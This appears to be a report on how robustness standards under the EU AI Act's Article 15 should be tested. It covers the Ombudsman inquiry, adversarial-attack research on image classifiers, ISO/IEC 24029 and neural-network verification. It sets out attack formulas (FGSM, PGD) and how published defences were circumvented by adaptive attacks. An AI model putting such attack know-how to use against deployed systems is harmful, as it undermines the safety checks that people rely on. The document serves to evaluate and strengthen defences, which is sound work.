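Industry-led bodies make seemingly technical decisions that determine what protection people get, such as whether to limit adversarial examples to small perturbations. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint concerned whether the Commission ensures that the standards bodies develop the AI standards in a transparent, inclusive and accountable way, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

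The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked the European Commission detailed questions about its role in reviewing the standards, the transparency of the process and the range of people who take part. The Commission replied in February 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 13 May, acknowledged that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and how its officials take part in JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, announced that she had asked the Commission for more transparency in the work of the organisations that draft the standards.

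Her request conflicts with the demand for speed. A small group of experts who already know the draft will finish it sooner than a large committee that includes trade unions, consumer groups and small firms. The October 2025 measures rely on such a small group. The JRC researchers attribute part of the original delay to the difficulty of reaching consensus on new projects and their scope. Making drafts easier to read takes less time than adding members to a committee. It would also let outside researchers point out problems like the narrow definition in prEN 18282 before the text becomes final.

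EU law already favours public access to finished standards. The Commission's 2025 request cites a judgment of 5 March 2024 in which the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission has since proposed free access to standards developed under EU law, new transparency duties for standards bodies and clearer rules on when common specifications can replace a missing standard. It also hopes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. A robustness standard that took four years from August 2026 would appear two years after the last of the postponed duties begins to apply, so the rules on common specifications may matter more for Article 15 than faster development.

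## Image classifiers: how claimed robustness fell when the tests got stronger

Whoever writes the adversarial tests for Article 15 can draw on about ten years of experiments with image classifiers. Most of these use either CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have published hundreds of models that are supposed to withstand attack. In two studies, from 2018 and 2020, other researchers re-tested 22 published defences and got round 20 of them, at least in part. In several cases a claimed accuracy of about 50% fell to nearly zero. Most of the developers had tested their defences, but with attacks that were too weak.

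### How an attack searches for a harmful change

The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, and on ImageNet they usually halve it. With the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the set of permitted alterations is

$$U(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le 8/255\},$$

where the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. People can barely see such a change. The threat model is usually also "white-box", which means that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights.

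A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so an attacker cannot try every combination and needs a direction in which to search. The loss in the weld example, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, gives no direction because it does not change until the answer changes. Attackers replace it with a smooth loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which rises as the model with weights $\theta$ becomes less confident of the right answer $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the picture $x$, written $\nabla_x L$, shows for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.

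The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient is only accurate close to the point where the attacker computed it, so one big step often misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

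$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for putting any value that has moved too far back to the edge of the permitted set.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran both attacks on a CIFAR-10 model they had trained to resist them. They also tested the model against attackers who lack its weights and have to compute the alteration on a substitute model.

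| Attack on the same model, limit 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with the same training | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A developer could truthfully print any of the last five figures on a data sheet as "accuracy under adversarial attack".

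When PGD fails on a picture, either no permitted alteration makes the model misclassify it or PGD did not find one that does, and the test result is the same either way. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. This model's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, so the 56.1% from FGSM was a valid upper bound but a poor estimate. A lower bound requires certified robustness, which is a proof that no permitted alteration works. Apart from sampling error, any error in a careless attack test overstates the product's robustness, and the test is often run by someone who wants to sell the product.

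### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues had produced their model by adversarial training, which builds the attack into the learning process. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The expression inside the minimum is the adversarial error from the weld example, with the smooth loss in place of the count of mistakes. The attacker alters the pictures to maximise this loss, and the developer chooses weights to minimise the result. In practice, the developer does both in turn for each batch of training pictures, first running a PGD attack on the current weights to alter the pictures (in seven steps of 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 model), then adjusting the weights so that the model classifies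 the altered pictures correctly. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

Adversarial training fails if it uses a weak attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM pictures, with a large limit on how much each could be changed, the networks had no resistance to PGD, a stronger attack. Network size also matters, because some small networks trained against PGD put every picture in the same class.

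Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the loss levelled off at about the same value nearly every time. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a model that resists PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They published their code and invited others to try to find a stronger attack.

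### Defences that only broke the search

The conjecture has held up well for adversarially trained models, but PGD was a poor measure of robustness for many other defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the defences in all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Because they did not select the weak ones, the result is good evidence about the field at the time.

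Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, but small alterations to an image could still fool the model. One of them, "thermometer encoding", turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it. Under an attack the developers had designed for the encoding, the model kept 50% accuracy, or 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the real model but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. This reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone does better than 30%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

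Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers tested it against a few fixed combinations of resizing and padding, and dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random combinations, which cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The re-test did not lower the robustness claimed for the remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, scored 47%.

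Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a broken search. One is that an attacker with less information does better. For example, alterations computed on a different model cut the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Another is that an attack with no limit on how much it can alter a picture still fails on some pictures, even though the attacker could replace the whole picture. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this test is not conclusive, because the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated check for masked gradients that caught 11 of 12 setups known to have the problem. The check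 is useful for screening, but twelve setups are a small sample. A standard can use the signs as grounds for rejecting a test report, but not for accepting a report because they are absent.

### Thirteen more defences

In 2017 almost no one tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the field. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the developers of all but one acknowledged that the attack worked.

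One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture alters which values are kept, and the loss changes so erratically that the gradient at one point is no guide to the gradient at the next. The developers ran PGD for 20 to 40 steps and claimed 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps, which still found adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each of 100 steps, a total of two million gradient computations per picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

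A second defence added noise to each picture and rejected any whose scores then shifted in a way that suggested an attack. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until the model's internal scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and adjusted the attack to account for the noise. The altered pictures always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

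A third defence used so much internal randomness that it misclassified an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the model got it wrong. Whether this counts as an attack depends on how many attempts the threat model allows, which few people would think to specify. At site A, attempts might be unlimited, since a welder can always take another photograph.

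| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-tested accuracy | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture first) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
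| Adversarial training alone | 45.8% | 47% | Athalye and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues did all this with existing tools. Many of the developers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is a problem for a standard, because two laboratories that follow the same test procedure should get the same result, and here the result depends on who is attacking.

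### A standard test and its present scores

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a partial remedy. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so testers cannot weaken it by tuning it badly. Two are improved versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, works by trial and error without using gradients.

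A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds, which is stricter than reporting the best single attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 400 of 1,000 pictures, with 300 pictures in common. Each attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on 500 pictures, which lowers it to 50%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. An early copy of its ranking, from late 2020, shows how well AutoAttack separates good defences from bad. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 65.87%, and the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the figure they had reported. Two defences from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 scored under 0.3%, barely better than an undefended model.

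In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 model now scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures. The top ImageNet model scores 62.12% under attack, with the smaller limit of 4/255, and 78.80% on unaltered pictures. In both cases, an attacker can make the model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

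For standard models, AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures seem close to the lowest any attack can find. In the 2020 ranking, where another attack had beaten AutoAttack, the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point. AutoAttack seems less reliable for unusual models. A k-Winners-Take-All model scored 18.50% in that ranking, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but such a gap is expected when a suite doesn't adapt its attacks to each model.

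*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, restricts its leaderboard to models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation of their own while classifying. These rules would exclude a product that compresses each photograph or crops it at random, even for innocent reasons, but a regulator has to deal with whatever is on the market. *RobustBench* also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, to stop developers from fitting their defences to its test suite. Developers would be much more tempted to do that if access to the European market depended on the score.

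### What robustness costs in accuracy

The top robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the best ordinary model 99.5%. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Part of the difference comes from better network designs, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models were still behind by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average is approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the models.

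Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data it is. Suppose a photograph of a weld contains one strong cue, which is right 95% of the time and which the attacker cannot change within the limit. It also contains a thousand faint cues, each hardly better than a coin toss but together right 99% of the time. A model trained for accuracy will use the faint cues. An attacker can reverse all of them with a tiny change, and the model then gets almost everything wrong. A robust model has to ignore the faint cues and accept 95% accuracy.

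Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that common image collections do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured how far apart pictures of different classes are and found the distance to be more than twice the usual limit on how much an attack may change a picture. If that holds for every pair, no altered picture within the limit could have come from two different classes, so a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. The loss of accuracy must then come from how models are trained.

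Both arguments are sound within limits. Tsipras and colleagues show that the conflict can occur in data they constructed. Yang and colleagues show that a good classifier exists for the pictures they measured, but not that any known training method will find it or that it will work on new pictures. Later results give Yang and colleagues some support. Between 2017 and 2024 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 46% to 75%, and the same models' accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 87% to 94%. If each gain in robustness required a fixed loss of ordinary accuracy, the second figure would have fallen. Larger networks, which Mądry and colleagues had already found to help, account for some of the improvement. But nobody has closed the gap, and on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, Bunzel puts the top robust model 20 points behind an ordinary one of similar design.

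The loss of ordinary accuracy matters to a buyer whichever side is right. If robust training raised the weld classifier's everyday error from 5% to 12%, it would misjudge more welds on every shift, even if nobody ever attacked it. A standard that sets a pass mark only for robust accuracy would push providers towards this trade-off without anyone having decided that it was worthwhile. The standard therefore also needs a minimum for ordinary accuracy, and both figures must come from the same model.

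### Beyond the limit used in training

A robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 does not guarantee any level of accuracy at 9/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack scores for small CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist a ten-step PGD attack: 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Mądry and colleagues saw a sharper drop in their model for handwritten digits, which lost its accuracy soon after the alterations exceeded the limit used in training.

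The kind of alteration matters as well as its size. A test can limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit model resisted such attacks well. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites later work in which PGD-trained models resisted mainly the kinds of attack used in their training. Neither limit covers changes such as a welder leaving the lamp off or somebody putting stickers on a road sign.

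The limit on an attacker's changes can also be too generous. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle. Mądry and colleagues point this out about a paper that claimed 70% accuracy at an even larger limit, a result no classifier could achieve against a competent attacker. Drafters can check that people who know the subject can still label the altered pictures correctly, because otherwise the test is impossible to pass.

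### What a requirement on adversarial testing has to fix

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within a distortion of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. It has four of the five parts of a testable requirement, lacking only the test procedure, which most of the defences above got wrong.

The test procedure has to specify how much computation the attacker can use. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap this, since a defence that makes an attack ten times slower has not made the model more robust. They are right about what robustness means, but a laboratory has to stop testing at some point. One solution is to replace a fixed number of steps with a stopping rule. The tester keeps doubling the computation until a doubling lowers the model's score by less than, say, half a point. The rule needs at least two attacks of different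 kinds, because the score can also level off when an attack isn't working properly, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

Shortening a robustness test can change which models pass. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a lighter version of AutoAttack, with only three of the four attacks and a quarter of the test pictures, and reports that the resulting scores were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. With a pass mark of 75%, a model that scores 74.8% on the full test would fail it but could pass the lighter one. The random choice of pictures can have an even larger effect. In a test with 1,000 pictures, it can move a score of 75% by 2.7 points in either direction.

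Adaptive attacks can be part of a repeatable test because any laboratory can check a successful one. Two experts may attack the same model and get different scores, but once one of them has found an altered picture that fools the model, another laboratory can confirm in seconds that the alteration is within the limit and that the model gets the picture wrong. (A model with random behaviour would have to be run on the picture many times.) A standard could therefore use two stages. The first would be a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, which gives a score that every laboratory can reproduce, and a model below the threshold would fail. In the second, somebody independent of the developer would attack the models that passed, with full access and a stated number of working days. This stage could only lower the score, and the attacker would have to hand over the altered pictures as evidence.

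Someone also has to keep the suite current. AutoAttack dates from 2020 and is still the usual test in 2026, so developers have had six years to adapt to it. A list of attacks printed in a European standard would be out of date for much of its life. The standard could fix the threat model and thresholds and leave the list to a named body that publishes dated versions. Each provider would declare which version it used. The standard would then have to specify what happens to a product already on sale when a new attack lowers its score from 50% to zero. These rules would not fit into the short clause on testing in prEN 18282 and would probably need a separate document.

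## ISO/IEC 24029: assessing the robustness of neural networks by proof and by sampling

Attack tests can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes two other kinds of evidence. A tester can prove that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer, or can try random alterations and estimate how often the answer changes. The series consists of an overview from 2021, a standard on proof from 2023 and a draft on statistical methods. Users have to define what their network should withstand, and they choose the pass mark themselves.

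### What each part obliges a user to do

Part 1 is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC (2021) sorts the methods for assessing robustness into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on stated datasets, so another tester can reproduce the result. Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds for every input in a set. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. Each covers a different aspect of robustness, and evaluators usually have to combine them.

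The report also sets out a workflow: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it and decide. If the network misses its goals, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may plan new tests or "modify or add metrics". This is sensible while engineers are still designing a product, but in a conformity assessment it would let a provider change the metrics until the product passed. A standard that borrows this workflow should therefore fix the metrics before the first test. The European committee JTC 21 adopted the report in December 2023 as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023).

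Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires users to describe the network's domain, the set of inputs it may receive, by clearly defined attributes such as the smallest size of a face in a picture. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2022) said only that a domain "needs to" have such attributes "to be of practical use". Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must also express a stability property. This can be a question with a threshold that the user supplies ("is the variation under this threshold?") or one with no pass mark ("what is the largest stable domain?"). Part 2 only recommends that training data represent the data expected in use.

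ISO/IEC circulated Part 3 as a draft dated 8 December 2025. According to ISO/IEC, voting closed on 28 April 2026, and the published wording may differ. The draft contains many more duties, which apply throughout the product's life. Before building the network, the user specifies robustness objectives and metrics. During validation, the user tests each kind of disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. Once the network is in operation, the user regularly collects representative data and retests against the same thresholds, as often as the risk requires.

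The last duty could have exposed the weld classifier's failure at site B soon after installation, if someone there had labelled the photographs. The draft also describes datasets made of "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the condition under test. Photographs of the same weld with the lamp on and off, as in the lamp test, would be such a pair. ISO/IEC do not require these pairs for every suspected cue.

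| Part | Status | Main duties | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, overview | Technical report, 2021 | None | None |
| 2, formal methods | International standard, 2023 | Define the domain by clear attributes; express a stability property before proving robustness to noise | The user supplies one where the property needs it |
| 3, statistical methods | Draft, December 2025 | Set and justify thresholds; test disturbances singly and combined; test again in use | The user chooses it |

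The draft is weakest on thresholds. The user must set one before the assessment, based on the task and good practice, and justify it in writing. If performance then drops by less than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. If the weld classifier's provider allows a drop of 20 percentage points between factories, the classifier counts as robust to a change of factory even if its accuracy falls from 95% at site A to 80% at site B.

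Users who set no threshold at the start may set one during development, after "a baseline performance evaluation". A provider can therefore measure the model first and set the threshold just below the result. An auditor could object to the written justification, but the standard gives no figure to support the objection.

The draft mentions adversarial robustness in several places, but its clause on how to measure it is two sentences long. Users can measure the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum alteration, and the clause lists the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent among the possible attacks. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was about ten points lower under projected gradient descent than under the fast gradient sign method, and the clause would let a developer report either figure.

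### How a proof works

ISO/IEC 24029 describes formal verification in three steps. The tester writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An example small enough to check by hand shows how each result arises.

A tiny crack detector receives two brightness values between 0 and 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has two hidden units,

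$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),$$

and its output is the score $s=h_1-h_2-0.4$. A positive score means "cracked". (The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, and most of the networks below use it.) For the photograph $(0.8,\,0.4)$ the hidden values are 1.2 and 0.4, so the score is 0.4 and the answer is "cracked". The tester wants to prove that the answer stays the same when each brightness value changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

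Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ it goes as follows:

1. $x_1$ lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and $x_2$ between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. $x_1+x_2$ therefore lies between 1.10 and 1.30. The smallest value of $x_1-x_2$ is $0.75-0.45=0.30$ and the largest is $0.85-0.35=0.50$. All of these are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
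3. The lowest possible score combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which gives $1.10-0.50-0.4=0.20$. The highest is $1.30-0.30-0.4=0.60$.

The score cannot fall below 0.20, so no permitted alteration changes the answer. This is a proof, and it covers infinitely many altered inputs with a few additions. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, whose inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, the same rule reads

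$$\text{lower}=W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b,\qquad \text{upper}=W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b,$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones.

With $\varepsilon=0.15$ the method gives a lowest score of $0.90-0.70-0.4=-0.20$, which would mean "sound", so the proof fails. The network is nevertheless robust at this limit, because both hidden units stay positive over the whole range and the score simplifies to $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)-0.4=2x_2-0.4$, which is never below 0.10. Interval bounds cannot prove this because they treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. The figure of −0.20 requires $x_1$ to be 0.65 in the first unit and 0.95 in the second, which is impossible for a single photograph.

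| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Score range from interval bounds | True score range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.50 | Proof |
| 0.15 | −0.20 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.70 | Inconclusive, though the network is robust |
| 0.25 | −0.55 to 1.25 | −0.10 to 0.90 | Inconclusive from the bounds; a search finds the counterexample $(0.8,\,0.15)$ |

The middle case can be proved with more work. If the tester cuts the range of $x_1$ into four equal slices and bounds each one separately, the lowest score in every slice is 0.025, and the four proofs together cover the whole range. A better method keeps each bound as a formula in $x_1$ and $x_2$ for as long as possible, so that the two copies of $x_1$ cancel out. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses both ideas. It carries linear formulas through the network and, if these don't settle the answer, splits the problem into cases, such as one where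 a given ReLU is active and one where it outputs zero. The number of cases can double with each split, so a network with 300 undecided units could need $2^{300}$ cases, far more than any computer can check. Verifiers therefore depend on settling most units without splitting.

An inconclusive result can come from how the network is written. A detector with the single hidden unit $h=\max(0,\,2x_2)$ and the score $h-0.4$ gives the same answers throughout the middle case, and interval bounds prove it robust at once. Relusplitter, a program from researchers at George Mason University, creates hard test problems by turning a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

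A standard therefore has to specify how to count inconclusive results. The safe rule is to count them as failures, which makes the certified score a lower limit on robust accuracy. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 60 of the weld classifier's 1,000 test photographs, an attack succeeds on 880, and neither method settles the other 60. The robust accuracy then lies between 6% and 12%. A proof must count only if the classifier labels the photograph correctly, since a verifier can also prove that a wrong answer is stable.

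### From collision avoidance to today's competition

The best-known early success of network verification involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked small neural networks meant to advise the aircraft whether and how to turn. The system has 45 of these networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs to each network describe the two aircraft, including their speeds and the distance between them. Each of the five outputs corresponds to one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest output.

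One of the ten properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This correctness requirement covers a whole region of possible encounters. ISO/IEC call such requirements global and contrast them with local ones, which cover the inputs around a single test input. They give air traffic as an example of a field where global properties are feasible because each input has a meaning. For photographs, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a cracked weld. People who verify image classifiers therefore nearly always use local properties, such as "every rotation of this picture by up to 5 degrees is still a car".

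Applying four of the ten properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The problems are now part of an annual contest, which allows 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the contest and reports that eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest set 3,618 problems in 30 groups, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to about 138 million.

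| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Right kind of advice in a region of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output above or below a given number |
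| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to one pixel, several or all |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a tool scores nothing for a problem if it runs out of time. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. A lattice network may have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a tool can cut the input range into slices, as in the small example above. A vision transformer with a thousandth as many parameters has 3,072 inputs. Its designers removed layers to make verification feasible, and the two versions classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, far fewer than the top model on RobustBench. The limit on changes to each picture is an eighth of the usual limit in attack tests.

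Some developers train networks to make their robustness easier to prove. One group of problems is used to compare ordinary training with two methods that work with whole ranges of inputs. A standard that required proofs would encourage such training. Like attack tests, it would also need a minimum for accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a network that gives the same answer to every input is the easiest to verify.

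A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. In their verification competition, Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. One group of problems contains counterexamples hidden from the usual attacks, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write over two months. Such a tool may be sound, but a laboratory that relies on it for certification needs independent evidence that it is. Requiring the laboratory to run a second verifier that uses a different method would add little burden.

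Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas a chip rounds every result, and two programs may round the same network differently. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both results could be correct under the contest rules. The organisers now require inputs to respect the limits exactly, and they run every counterexample in one fixed software version. The result can still depend on the software in cases very close to the boundary. In draft Part 3, ISO/IEC recommend testing the network again statistically when it moves to hardware with different arithmetic. A provider who has proved a property of the original network should run these tests or repeat the proof for the version that runs on the product.

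### What 299 trials without a failure support

Sampling needs no knowledge of the network's interior and works at any size. Suppose a model fails a fraction $p$ of the time under some random disturbance. The chance that it survives $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that $p$ is below 1%, the tester picks $n$ large enough that a model with a failure rate of 1% would rarely survive:

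$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

If a model completes 299 trials without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The confidence describes the test procedure, meaning that a model that fails 1% of the time or more would pass at most one time in twenty. If the plan allows for one failure, the tester needs 473 trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed without a failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate, which gives about three million for a rate below one in a million. For a rate below one in a thousand, the exact number is 2,995.

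The calculation is not valid if the provider can repeat a failed test with a new sample. A model with a failure rate of 1% passes a single test about 5% of the time, but it passes at least one of ten tests about 40% of the time. A standard that uses this method has to limit the number of attempts or require the provider to report all of them.

Trials must also be independent and match the claim. If the tester takes one photograph of a cracked weld and adds random noise to it 299 times, the result applies only to that photograph and that type of noise. To support a claim about cracked welds at site A, each trial needs new noise and a new random draw from the cracked welds that site A produces. Neither experiment tests the effect of switching off the lamp, because the random noise does not reproduce that change.

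It also doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, because random changes and chosen changes have very different effects on a large input. Take a model that adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and whose answer changes only if the total falls by $554\varepsilon$. If each pixel randomly rises or falls by $\varepsilon$, the changes mostly cancel out. Their typical sum is $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon\approx 55\varepsilon$, a tenth of what a failure requires, and the chance of failure in one trial is below 1 in $10^{21}$, so no laboratory would ever see one. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the harmful direction for every pixel and lower the total by $3072\varepsilon$, more than five times as much as needed. The model's robust accuracy on inputs with this margin or less is therefore practically zero, despite its near-zero failure rate under random noise.

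For rare failures, draft Part 3 refers to methods that steer the sampling towards failure. In multi-level splitting, for example, the tester keeps the samples that came closest to failing and explores around them, which takes far fewer trials than finding a one-in-a-million failure by random sampling. These methods still estimate the probability of failure under a chosen disturbance. ISO/IEC rightly call such statistical approaches "not sound", which in this field means they can miss a failure.

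### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee from random trials

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), found a way to use random trials against attackers after all, by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the original classifier $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

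$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

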